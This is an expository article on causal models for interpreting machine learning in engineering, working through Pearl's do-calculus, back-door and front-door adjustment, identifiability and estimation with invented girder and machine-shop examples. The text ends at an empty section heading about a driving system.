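# Causal models as a way to interpret machine learning in engineering

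## What does a causal model add to a model that only predicts?

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system affect which others, so that an analyst can work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a widely used form, the structural causal model, in the 1990s. Epidemiologists and social scientists adopted it early, and engineers did so later and more slowly. Naser (2022), in *Causality, Causal Discovery, and Causal Inference in Structural Engineering*, searched a database of scholarly papers and found only 27 from structural engineering, over two decades, that used the terms causality, causal discovery or causal inference. Causal models appeal to engineers because machine learning models often predict accurately but give little idea of why a building, a beam or a machine behaves as it does, or of what would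 happen if its design changed.

### The models that engineers learn from data

Some engineering predictions come straight from physics. A steel beam in bending fails when the applied moment exceeds its plastic modulus (a measure of the cross-section's shape and size) multiplied by the steel's yield strength. Naser uses this formula to calculate that one common beam fails at 361.6 kilonewton-metres, and the same formula gives the failure moment for a larger section or a weaker steel. Many problems have no such formula, or have equations that take too long to solve for every design. Engineers then use a data-driven model, in which the relation between inputs and output is fitted to data rather than derived from physical equations.

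A surrogate model is a fast data-driven model trained to imitate a slow physical simulation. In *Using causal inference to avoid fallouts in data-driven parametric analysis*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated an office building in EnergyPlus, which calculates a building's energy use, varying its height, window size, insulation standard and heating system. They trained four kinds of model on the results, including a decision tree and a neural network. With all the inputs available, the models accounted for 86 to 96 per cent of the variation in heating energy per square metre.

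Other models learn from the sensors of a working system. A model fitted to records of a heated building's temperatures and energy use can forecast how the rooms will respond to the next hour of heating, which a controller needs to know. Jiang and Kazmi studied data-driven models of this thermal behaviour in 2025, according to *Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits* (2026). Models can also learn from laboratory tests, such as fire tests on reinforced-concrete columns. These record the load, the strength of the concrete and whether it spalled, meaning that pieces of its surface broke away in the heat. Naser plots such records, and a classifier fitted to them would predict spalling in an untested column.

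Engineers call these models black boxes. Chen and colleagues list "trustfulness issues" and the need for large amounts of data among the drawbacks of data-driven methods, and describe physical simulation as interpretable but slow. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, argues that deep neural networks are hard to interpret because they can contain millions of parameters and have no internal quantities that a person would recognise, such as a temperature or a stress. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small network with 697 parameters on points sampled from a hilly surface defined by a short formula. The network reproduced the surface by fitting many flat facets together. In the formula, the coefficient 2.0 sets the size of the bump in the middle, but no single parameter in the network does.

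Analysts can choose a model simple enough to read, such as a sum of one-variable curves, or keep a complex model and apply a feature-attribution method such as SHAP, which divides one prediction among the model's inputs. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) argues that both approaches show only how a model uses correlations in its data, while many decisions require knowledge of causes.

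### A causal model of rusting girders

A system of three variables is enough to show the gap. Naser uses a steel plate girder, its anti-corrosion coating and its corrosion as an example, to which one can add the saltiness of the site. Let S be 1 for a girder near the sea and 0 for one inland, let C be 1 for a coated girder and 0 for a bare one, and let R be the steel lost to rust in ten years, in micrometres. With figures invented for the purpose, the system might be:

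- S = U_S
- C = f(S, U_C)
- R = (100 + 300 × S) × (1 − 0.5 × C) + U_R

Salt quadruples the rusting, a coating halves it, and the function f describes how owners decide which girders to coat. The three U terms represent noise from all other unmeasured influences, such as a scratch in the paint or a leaking joint above the girder. The noise in R averages zero.

This is a structural causal model. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) formally defines such a model as having four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved noise variables, a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The causal graph leaves out the functions and the distribution and shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here S → C, S → R and C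 → R. It normally has no loops.

The equations work in one direction only. Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that algebraic equations are symmetrical, so the third line could be solved for S and read as if rust affected how near the sea is. The geneticist Sewall Wright added arrows to his equations in the 1920s to rule out such readings. Pearl adds that the assumptions of a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow allows an influence of any strength, which the data may show to be tiny, whereas leaving an arrow out assumes there is no influence. Treating the noise terms U_C and U_R as independent likewise assumes that the owners' choice and the rusting share no unmeasured cause.

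To intervene is to set a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(C = 1) for coating a girder regardless of where it stands. In the model, the analyst replaces the equation for C with C = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Leaving them unchanged relies on an assumption that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy: each equation describes a mechanism that stays the same when someone interferes with another. They warn that this assumption does not always hold, since a medical treatment may alter the patient's behaviour or the way doctors measure the outcome. On a bridge, it would fail if paint hid rust from an inspector.

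The amount of rust on girders that already have a coating can differ greatly from the amount there would be if the owner coated every girder. Suppose that half the girders stand near the sea, and that owners coat nine in ten of those but only one in ten of the inland ones. Bare girders lose an average of 400 micrometres of steel by the sea and 100 inland, while coated girders lose 200 and 50. Because most coated girders are by the sea and most bare ones are inland, the records show an average loss of 185 micrometres for coated girders and 130 for bare ones. Yet the average loss would be 125 micrometres if the owner coated every girder and 250 if the owner left them all bare. In Pearl's notation, the records give P(R | C = 1), the distribution of rust among girders that happen to have a coating. The owner wants P(R | do(C = 1)), the distribution if every girder were coated.

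Observing a variable at some value and setting it to that value lead to the same prediction when nothing that influences the choice of value also influences the outcome. This would hold if engineers tossed a coin to decide which girders to coat. Graham (2022) observes in *Causal inference for data centric engineering* that engineers rarely intervene this way, because they target their interventions at the places that need them. Among the data-driven models described above, a surrogate can answer what-if questions about a simulation if the engineer draws the simulation's inputs at random and independently. The runs it is trained on then amount to an experiment. Sensor records from a building whose controller turns up the heating in cold weather are much more like records of the girders, because the controller also intervenes in response to need.

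### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The salty air in the girder example is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. A third variable can also be a mediator, through which a cause acts on its effect, or a collider, a common effect of two variables. The table gives an example of each from building design, based on *Introducing Causal Inference in the Energy-Efficient Building Design Process* (Chen, Abualdenien and colleagues, 2022).

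| Role of the middle variable M | Arrows | Example | Path while M varies freely | Path once the analyst holds M fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← M → Y | Building area affects both structural strength and energy efficiency | open | closed |
| Mediator | X → M → Y | Storey height affects volume, and volume affects heating load | open | closed |
| Collider | X → M ← Y | Building area and occupancy both affect operating cost | closed | open |

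An open path between two variables makes them statistically associated. If a designer ignores building area, strength and efficiency will appear linked, and the designer may conclude that changing the strength would change the energy use. Comparing only buildings of equal area removes that false link.

Controlling for a mediator in the same way removes a real part of the effect. A greater storey height enlarges the volume, the external walls and the windows, so the building needs more heat. A designer who compares only buildings of equal volume, wall area and window area leaves out the heat demand that height adds through these mediators. The comparison shows at most the direct effect, the part that does not pass through them. A designer who wants to know how taller storeys would change the heating load needs the total effect.

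Colliders, which are common effects of two variables, are less intuitive. Suppose area and occupancy are unrelated across all buildings. Among buildings with the same operating cost, a larger one will still tend to have fewer occupants, since otherwise it would cost more to run. Holding the common effect fixed has created an association between its causes. In Pearl's example of two coin tosses, once someone reveals that at least one coin landed tails, the outcome of one carries information about the other. Analysts can create such an association without filtering any data, because adding a variable to a model's inputs also holds it fixed when they read off the model's response to another input. Chen and colleagues therefore single out colliders as what engineers should watch for when selecting inputs.

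A rule called d-separation covers larger graphs, which combine the three patterns. A path is any sequence of arrows that links X to Y, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a fork (X ← M → Y) or a chain (X → M → Y) on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its effects. If a landlord sets the rent to recover the operating cost, rent is an effect of that collider, so comparing buildings of equal rent also opens the path between area and occupancy, though the resulting association is weaker. If the set blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent in any data the model could generate once the analyst holds the set fixed.

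Observations can therefore contradict a graph, but only where arrows are missing. The girder graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence, and no amount of recorded data could contradict it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) points out that the answer from a graph of exactly this shape must rest entirely on the assumptions drawn into it.

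The rule also helps catch mistakes in reasoning about data. In the fire tests that Naser plots, columns under heavier loads also have stronger concrete. Naser concludes that load and strength are independent once one knows whether the column spalled, because spalling seems to occur at every load and strength. This does not support the conclusion, because it concerns how spalling depends on load and strength, which could still be related to each other among the spalled columns. If both influence spalling, then spalling is a collider between them, and we would expect holding it fixed to add association.

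### Three levels of question about one girder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Naser illustrates with the plate girder. At the level of association, an engineer asks how much corrosion to expect in an uncoated steel girder after ten years of service. The answer depends on P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given an observation x. An experienced engineer who knows the steel grade and the surroundings can estimate this probability, and so can a model fitted to inspection records.

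At the level of intervention, the question is how coating the girder will affect its corrosion, written P(y | do(x)). An experiment can answer it. Recorded data can sometimes answer it too, if the analyst adds a causal graph and applies Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting the effect of an intervention in terms of the recorded data.

At the counterfactual level, the question is how much this particular girder would have corroded after fifteen years if it had been aluminium, given that it was steel and corroded as much as it did. This is written P(y_x | x′, y′), where x is the imagined material and x′ and y′ are the actual material and corrosion. Nobody can test the same girder twice, so Naser suggests building twins, one in steel and one in aluminium. This would probably give a realistic answer, but a twin does not share the original's scratched paint or leaking joint. A structural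 causal model can carry those peculiarities into the imagined case through its noise terms. Wang and colleagues show that the two upper levels can give different answers, using a $10,000 prize for correctly guessing a coin toss. As a policy, guessing heads is worth as much as guessing tails, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

Answers to higher-level questions determine the answers to lower-level ones, but not the reverse. In the girder example, a second model could reverse the arrow between salt and coating, so that painting a girder gives it a 90% chance of being a seaside girder. This is absurd, but with suitable numbers the second model generates exactly the same records as the original. It also implies that coating every girder would lead to an average loss of 185 micrometres, while the original model gives 125. We can reject the second model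 because we know that paint does not move girders, but the records do not contain that knowledge. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Gendron and colleagues summarise, states more generally that for a model that answers questions of association, one can find another that gives the same answers to all of those questions but different answers about interventions.

Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning works at the level of association, however deep the network, as long as it optimises some property of observed data without reference to anything outside the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised and unsupervised learning at this first level, but it places the multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying out actions, at the second. The level thus depends on where the information comes from. A network trained on the results of deliberate trials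 has second-level information that a simple regression on passive records lacks.

Many statisticians write the same questions in the notation of potential outcomes. Each girder has two potential outcomes, the rust it would show with a coating, Y(1), and the rust it would show without one, Y(0). Only one of them occurs. The effect of coating is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), and the probability that Y(1) = y is P(y | do(C = 1)). Graham prefers this notation for engineering and extends it from yes-or-no treatments to quantities such as length, volume and capacity. Wang and colleagues regard the two notations as largely translatable. The main practical difference is that an analyst who uses potential outcomes usually states assumptions about one effect at a time, while a structural causal model with independent noise requires assumptions about the whole system.

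### Explaining a model and explaining the world

An analyst who wants to know why a model gave a certain output has the whole model and can rerun it with any inputs, as often as needed, so every what-if question about the model has an answer. Explaining why a beam, machine or building behaves as it does is harder, because its inputs vary together and trials cost money. A correct explanation of the model's output can be a wrong explanation of the physical system's behavior.

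Suppose a model predicts rust from the coating alone. It predicts 185 micrometres for a coated girder, compared with an average of about 158 for all girders. The prediction is above average because the girder has a coating. This correctly explains the model's prediction, and anyone can check it by changing the input to "bare", which lowers the prediction to 130. But it doesn't explain what causes rust, and an owner who stripped off the paint because of it would double the corrosion.

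Adding the site's saltiness to the inputs would fix this model, but adding inputs doesn't always help. Zapata Gonzalez describes a model that predicts an outcome from every available variable, including some that affect one another. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed then gives an invalid what-if answer, because in the real system the change would have spread to other variables. In the building example, an analyst can raise the storey height in the model from three metres to four without changing the wall area, but the prediction then doesn't describe any building the designer could get by making the storeys taller. Zapata Gonzalez proposes a causal alternative, in which the analyst fits one model for each variable from its direct causes and passes the change along the arrows of the causal graph.

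Explaining how a predictive model computes its output does not show what causes the outcome in the world. Buijsman discusses methods that extract a small set of structural equations from a trained network. On one narrow task, equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the behaviour of a seven-billion-parameter language model in 85 per cent of test cases, which is a real achievement in explaining a computation. But Buijsman also describes a hospital model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Equations extracted faithfully from that model would represent asthma itself as protective. Buijsman advises treating extracted equations as candidates to be refined by actual interventions, and not assuming that accurate predictions guarantee a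 good explanation.

The predictive and causal questions have the same answer when the training data come from a proper experiment, or when the inputs include the confounders and leave out the mediators and colliders. Checking the second condition requires a causal graph or equivalent knowledge. Graham notes that prediction and identifying an effect are separate aims, since a model can predict well without any of its parameters measuring a cause, and a correctly measured cause may be of little use for prediction.

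### What advocates in engineering claim

The case for causal models in engineering rests on four claims, which need different kinds of evidence. One is that they improve interpretability. Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that a causal graph makes a data-driven model interpretable and lets designers test it against their own experience, and *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of home insulation, calls the graphs "systematic and transparent". A graph does show its author's assumptions, but for the reasons just given, it may not explain how a particular black-box model behaves.

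Advocates also claim that causal models answer what-if questions correctly. In their 2023 study of the office building, Chen and colleagues say they proved that data-driven modelling needs causal analysis because the results can be biased without it. Zapata Gonzalez reports what-if answers competitive with those of black-box models. This is in principle the strongest of the four claims, since it follows mathematically if the graph is right. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that in practice nobody can confirm that a graph is exactly correct, but argues for using it anyway as the best available statement of what people know.

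Robustness means that predictions hold up when conditions change. If owners began to coat every girder, a model that had learned to expect 185 micrometres on coated steel would be wrong by half, but the causal equation for rust would still hold. Pearl states that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, while Gendron and colleagues offer a similar idea only as a hypothesis. *Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits* reports Jiang and Kazmi's finding that causal models of buildings did better outside the conditions of their training data. *CaberNet* (2025) applies causal methods to predicting the energy use of heating and air conditioning across different settings. A causal equation still holds when different girders are coated, but a change in the paint's chemistry would make it as out of date as the correlation.

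The last claimed benefit is trust. Zapata Gonzalez expects clearer models to lead to more informed and reliable decisions. Trust is useful to an engineer only when the model is right, and a tidy diagram could increase reliance on the model whether it is right or wrong. Zapata Gonzalez evaluated the models on one generated dataset and a set of benchmarks, but evidence about trust has to come from the people who use the models.

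## How can recorded data show the effect of a change that nobody tried?

To answer what-if questions correctly, a causal model needs a method for using records of what happened to predict what an action would do. The engineer supplies a causal graph, and finding the right one is a problem in itself. Mathematical rules then show whether the graph and the records together are enough to determine the answer. If they are, the rules give a formula that uses only quantities an analyst can count in the records.

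### Adjusting for the surroundings

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 girders for serious corrosion. Half stand in harsh surroundings, such as a coast, and half in mild ones. Owners have coated 400 of the girders in harsh surroundings but only 100 of those in mild surroundings. With invented figures again, the records might look like this:

| Surroundings | Coated girders | Corroded | Bare girders | Corroded |
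|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Coated girders corroded less often than bare ones in both harsh and mild surroundings. Yet coating looks harmful overall, because 25 per cent of all the coated girders corroded and only 18 per cent of the bare ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl argues in the 2009 overview that it puzzled them for a century because they had no vocabulary for causes.

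The surroundings affect both the owners' choice and the corrosion, so they open a path coating ← surroundings → corrosion. This is a back-door path, meaning a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a test for choosing an adjustment set, the back-door criterion. A set of variables Z passes the test if

- Z contains no effect of X, direct or indirect, and
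- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

When Z passes, the effect of setting X is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The analyst finds the outcome rate at each value of Z and averages these rates, weighting each by how common that value is among all girders. If every girder had a coating, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% would corrode. If no girder had a coating, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% would corrode. Coating therefore prevents corrosion in about one girder in eight. The raw comparison averages the same four rates but weights them by P(z | x). For coated girders, it uses the mix of surroundings found among those girders alone, which gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

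The data alone cannot justify the adjustment. Suppose the same table instead divided the girders by whether moisture had collected against the steel, and owners had tossed coins to decide which girders to coat. Because the coating traps moisture, 400 of the 500 coated girders would be damp, compared with 100 of the 500 bare ones. Moisture would be a mediator, and the back-door criterion would exclude it because it is an effect of coating. The raw comparison would then be the right one, and owners would do better to leave the girders bare.

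An analyst can often choose among several adjustment sets. Pearl shows that the direct causes of X always suffice if the analyst has recorded all of them and the noise terms are independent. For the girders, these are all the factors the owners considered when they decided what to coat. Adjusting for additional variables can introduce bias. Suppose that an old inspection score depends on the owner's budget, which also affects coating, and on the bridge's drainage, which also affects corrosion. The score is then a collider on the path coating ← budget → score ← drainage → corrosion. Adjusting for the score alone opens this path, even though the inspection took place before the coating.

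### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door criterion applies only when the analyst has recorded enough variables to block every back-door path. Pearl's do-calculus is more general. Each of its three rules permits one kind of change to an expression containing do( ) if the graph passes a d-separation test. The tests use copies of the graph with some arrows deleted. Deleting the arrows into a variable represents setting it from outside, while deleting the arrows out of it removes its effects and leaves only its back-door paths. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W stand for any non-overlapping sets of variables, and W or X may be empty.

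- Rule 1, dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3, dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. The analyst keeps the arrows into any member of Z that affects a variable in W.

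In words, an analyst may ignore an observation that carries no further information about the outcome. Observing Z at a value has the same implications for Y as setting it there if no back-door path from Z to Y remains open. An analyst may also drop an action that cannot influence the outcome. This last rule needs its exception because W may contain an effect of Z. Observing that effect gives information about the causes of Z when nobody has intervened, but none when somebody has set Z by hand, so dropping the action may change the prediction for Y.

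Two of these rules are enough to prove the back-door formula for the girders. Let C be coating, S surroundings and R corrosion. Ordinary probability gives P(r | do(c)) = Σ_s P(r | do(c), s) P(s | do(c)). Without the arrow out of C, the only path from C to R runs through S, and conditioning on S blocks it, so the exchange rule turns P(r | do(c), s) into P(r | c, s). Without the arrow into C, the only path from C to S runs through the collider R, which blocks it, so P(s | do(c)) equals P(s), meaning that painting a girder does not change its surroundings.

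In *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, first published in 2006), Huang and Valtorta prove that the rule for dropping an observation is redundant, because whenever it applies, the analyst can exchange the observation for an action and then drop the action.

### When the confounder is missing from the records

The rules are most useful when nobody has recorded the confounder. Consider a machine shop where operators choose a slow setting (X = 0) or a fast one (X = 1) for each part. The tool stays cool (Z = 0) or gets hot (Z = 1), and the part is sound (Y = 0) or defective (Y = 1). The operator's skill affects both the choice of setting and the chance of a defect, and the shop has no record of it. Assume for now that the setting affects defects only by heating the tool. The graph is X → Z → Y, with an unrecorded U in X ← U → Y. Half the parts were made at each setting, with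 these invented results:

| Setting | Parts with a hot tool | Defects when the tool is cool | Defects when the tool is hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (X = 0) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Fast (X = 1) | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The fast setting produced 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.36 defects per part, and the slow one 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. The raw difference is 0.22. The analyst cannot use the back-door formula to correct it, because only skill would block the back-door path. Pearl's front-door criterion uses the mediator instead. It requires that

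- Z lies on every directed path from X to Y,
- no back-door path from X to Z is open, and
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

The derivation finds the effect of the setting on temperature, then the effect of temperature on defects, and joins the two.

1. Effect of the setting on temperature. Delete the arrow out of X. The one remaining path, X ← U → Y ← Z, has a collider at Y, so the exchange rule gives P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
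2. Effect of temperature on defects. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, do(z)) P(x′ | do(z)), where x′ runs over both settings.
3. Delete the arrow into Z. The collider at Y again separates X from Z, so the analyst may drop the action and replace P(x′ | do(z)) with P(x′). Heating the tool by hand does not change which setting the operator chose.
4. Delete the arrow out of Z instead. The remaining path, Z ← X ← U → Y, passes through X, which blocks it. The exchange rule replaces P(y | x′, do(z)) with P(y | x′, z), so P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′). This is the back-door formula with the setting as the adjustment set.
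5. Joining the effects. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).
6. Delete the arrows into X and out of Z. Nothing then links Z to Y, so the exchange rule turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | do(x), do(z)).
7. Delete the arrows into X and into Z. Nothing then links X to Y, so the analyst may drop do(x) and is left with P(y | do(z)).

Putting the results of steps 1 and 4 into step 5 gives the front-door formula:

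P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The shop's records contain every term on the right. A cool tool would lead to defects in 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 of parts, and a hot tool in 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.35. Running everything at the fast setting would give a defect rate of 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.31, and running everything at the slow setting would give 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.19. The causal difference is 0.12, a little over half the raw difference.

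To check this, suppose that skilled operators made three quarters of the slow parts and one quarter of the fast ones, and that skill cuts the defect rate by 20 percentage points at either temperature. These assumptions reproduce the whole table, and computing the effect directly from them also gives 0.12. The other 0.10 of the raw difference comes from skill. An analyst who compared fast and slow parts at equal temperature would find exactly this 0.10, so ordinary adjustment for the mediator would leave only the bias.

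### Is the front-door condition plausible in a workshop?

The example works because the graph omits several arrows that a machinist would probably want to draw. A faster cut can also make the tool vibrate, which spoils the surface without any heating. A skilled operator may direct the coolant better, so skill would affect temperature other than through the setting. Hard metal can both heat the tool and crack, which makes hardness a common cause of temperature and defects. Omitting these arrows is more plausible where coolant flow is automatic, the metal is uniform and the setting is a heating control.

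An analyst cannot tell from the records when the condition fails. Suppose that skill is irrelevant and that the fast setting causes 10 extra defects per 100 parts by vibration. The table would be the same, but the raw difference of 0.22 would be the true effect, and the front-door answer of 0.12 would miss nearly half of it. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test of whether cause and outcome become independent once the analyst holds the mediator fixed. If they do, the mediator carries the whole effect and has no hidden common cause with the outcome, except in contrived cases. The machining records fail this test, since a gap of 0.10 remains at each temperature. But hidden skill and vibration would both produce that gap, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

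Researchers in other fields have also had trouble finding convincing front-door cases. The economist Guido Imbens, in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), doubts that even a frequently cited study of job training meets the condition, and thinks the lack of real examples hinders the use of causal graphs in economics. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the criterion as "virtually absent" from social science, but notes that the conditions only need to hold among cases with the same values of recorded variables. Recording the hardness of each batch in the workshop would remove one of the objections.

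*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports renewed interest in the front-door formula and a few recent medical uses. One studied ambulances equipped to treat strokes. Nobody had recorded how staff decided whether to wait for such an ambulance, so the researchers used the time from dispatch to treatment as the mediator. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) widens the class of graphs for which the formula is valid, but an engineer must still justify every arrow left out of the graph.

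### Identifiable and not identifiable

An effect is identifiable if the recorded data and the graph determine it. Under the definition in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same data must give the same effect, even if their equations differ.

An effect may not be identifiable when a common cause is unrecorded. Without the column for surroundings, the inspector's records would show only that 25 per cent of coated girders and 18 per cent of bare ones corroded. One model that fits these figures has no confounding, and in it coating raises the corrosion rate by 7 percentage points. Another is the original model, in which coating lowers the rate by 12.5 points. Both models are compatible with a graph that has an arrow from coating to corrosion and an unrecorded common cause of the two, so for that graph the effect is not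 identifiable, however many girders are recorded in the same way.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules could derive every identifiable effect. In 2006 Huang and Valtorta, and separately Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that they can. By this completeness theorem, any effect that is identifiable from the graph and the recorded data can be rewritten without do( ) using only the rules and ordinary probability. Huang and Valtorta also present an algorithm that returns either a formula for the effect or FAIL. An engineer who gets FAIL knows that no other analysis of the same records under the same graph can identify the effect.

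The theorem covers the classical problem, in which one data set records all the observed variables together. Engineering records are often split across data sets, with different sensors on different machines. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm the classical theorem but show that it does not extend to arbitrary mixtures of data. Their counterexample has four recorded variables and three data sets, each covering only two of the variables. The data determine how another pair of the variables vary together, but no sequence of the rules can derive the answer. When records are split in this way, the lack of a derivation therefore does not prove that a question is unanswerable.

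Even when an effect is not identifiable, the records can still limit how large it could be. In the reduced girder table, 125 of the 500 coated girders corroded, and anywhere from none to all of the 500 bare ones might have corroded if their owners had coated them. The corrosion rate with every girder coated therefore lies between 12.5 and 62.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the rate with every girder bare lies between 9 and 59 per cent. Coating could therefore change the corrosion rate by anything from a fall of 46.5 percentage points to a rise of 53.5. This range is too wide to help the owner, but it follows from the data without any assumption about surroundings.

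To get a single answer, the engineer needs more data or stronger assumptions. Recording the surroundings would answer the girder question. Pearl also describes surrogate experiments, in which the engineer randomises something easier to control than X. In medicine, researchers can vary people's diet to learn about the effects of cholesterol. A workshop might vary coolant flow at random to learn how tool temperature affects defects. This works if coolant affects defects only through temperature and no hidden variable affects both temperature and defects.

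Graham uses simulated engineering data to test two methods that rely on extra assumptions. One is an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment and has no other link to the outcome. Graham simulates the effect of urban density on car use, leaving the confounders unrecorded and using local geology as the instrument. The true effect is −1.0. A regression that ignores the confounders gives −0.80, and the instrument gives −1.00. An instrument that violates the conditions gives −0.50, which is further from the true effect than the regression's estimate. The method also assumes a linear relation, and Pearl shows that without some such restriction an instrument cannot identify the effect.

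The other method uses repeated measurements of the same units to cancel the effect of any hidden trait that stays constant. In Graham's simulation of road widening, the true effect on traffic speed is zero. Pooling all the data gives a large false effect of −0.99, while a model that allows each unit its own baseline gives −0.001. When the hidden trait changes over time, all the repeated-measurement models are biased.

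A cautious engineer may draw an arrow wherever an influence is possible. Pearl shows that adding arrows can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable, but can never make an unidentifiable effect identifiable unless the engineer also assumes something about the form of the equations. Extra arrows can therefore leave more questions unanswerable, whereas omitting a real arrow can produce a precise but wrong answer.

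### Positivity

Suppose owners had coated every girder in harsh surroundings. The back-door formula would need the corrosion rate of bare girders there, but no such girders would exist. Positivity requires every value of X in the question to have a probability above zero at every value of the adjustment set. Graham, who calls this common support or overlap, points out that a treatment effect makes no sense for a group that could never have gone without the treatment. Engineering data can easily violate this requirement, because safety rules and controllers often prescribe one action for each situation.

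Formal results on identifiability also assume that every combination of recorded values has a positive probability. Huang and Valtorta define an identifiable effect as one that an analyst can compute from any distribution that meets this condition. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives an example in which the condition fails. Two treatments are copies of the same hidden coin toss, so they always have the same value. Methods based on do-calculus classify their joint effect as identifiable and return a formula, but the formula contains the outcome rate for combinations that never occur. Software that always raises cutting speed and feed rate together would create the same problem in a workshop, because the machine's records could not show what happens when only one of them rises.

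Many problems do not require every combination of values to have positive probability. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most effects are not identifiable without some positivity condition, but that in a standard case each treatment only needs to be possible at each value of the adjustment variable. For continuous quantities such as temperature, the condition concerns densities, because any exact value has probability zero. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) shows that an equation between an action and an observation can hold for almost every value and still fail at a particular one. An engineer who asks about one exact setting needs a further condition to rule this out.

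### From a formula to a number

Identification determines which formula would give the right answer with unlimited data, and estimation computes that formula from the data at hand. With one yes-or-no adjustment variable, an analyst can do this by counting. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations, more combinations than the inspector has girders, so the analyst must fit a statistical model, which may be wrong.

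Regression fits the outcome as a function of the treatment and the adjustment set, then averages its predictions with the treatment held at each value. Inverse-probability weighting estimates each unit's chance of receiving the treatment it got, called the propensity score, and weights the unit by the inverse of that chance. Girders in harsh surroundings had an 80 per cent chance of being coated, so each coated one counts as 1.25 girders. Those in mild surroundings had a 20 per cent chance, so each coated one counts as five. The weighted number of corroded girders among those coated is 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175 in 1,000, or 17.5 per cent, as before.

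Graham compares these methods on simulated road data. Speed cameras are placed on dangerous roads, so a variable X affects both the presence of a camera and the rate of collisions. The true effect of a camera is −5.0. Graham generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 road links each and applied every method to each data set. The table includes a doubly robust method, which combines a regression with the weights and is designed to work if either part is correct.

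| Method | Error built into the method | Average estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | none | −5.00 | 0.08 |
| Regression | leaves out X | −3.15 | 3.51 |
| Weighting | none | −4.95 | 2.05 |
| Weighting | random numbers as propensity scores | +3.70 | 78.50 |
| Doubly robust | regression leaves out X | −4.94 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust | random numbers as propensity scores | −4.98 | 0.31 |
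| Doubly robust | both errors | −3.13 | 3.83 |

Leaving out X is a failure of identification. The estimates vary no more from one data set to the next than the correct ones do, so an engineer with a single data set would see a narrow margin of error around the wrong number, and more data would narrow it further. By contrast, the correct weighting method is right on average, but its estimates have about 24 times the variance of the regression's, probably in part because positivity nearly fails. In Graham's set-up, a link with X = 6 has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting a camera, so a rare link without one counts as about 150 links.

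The doubly robust method protects against a mistake in one of its two models, but not against a confounder missing from both. Graham adds that no objective test can show whether the recorded variables include all the confounders, so this judgement has to come from knowledge of the system.

### A driving system's missed objects

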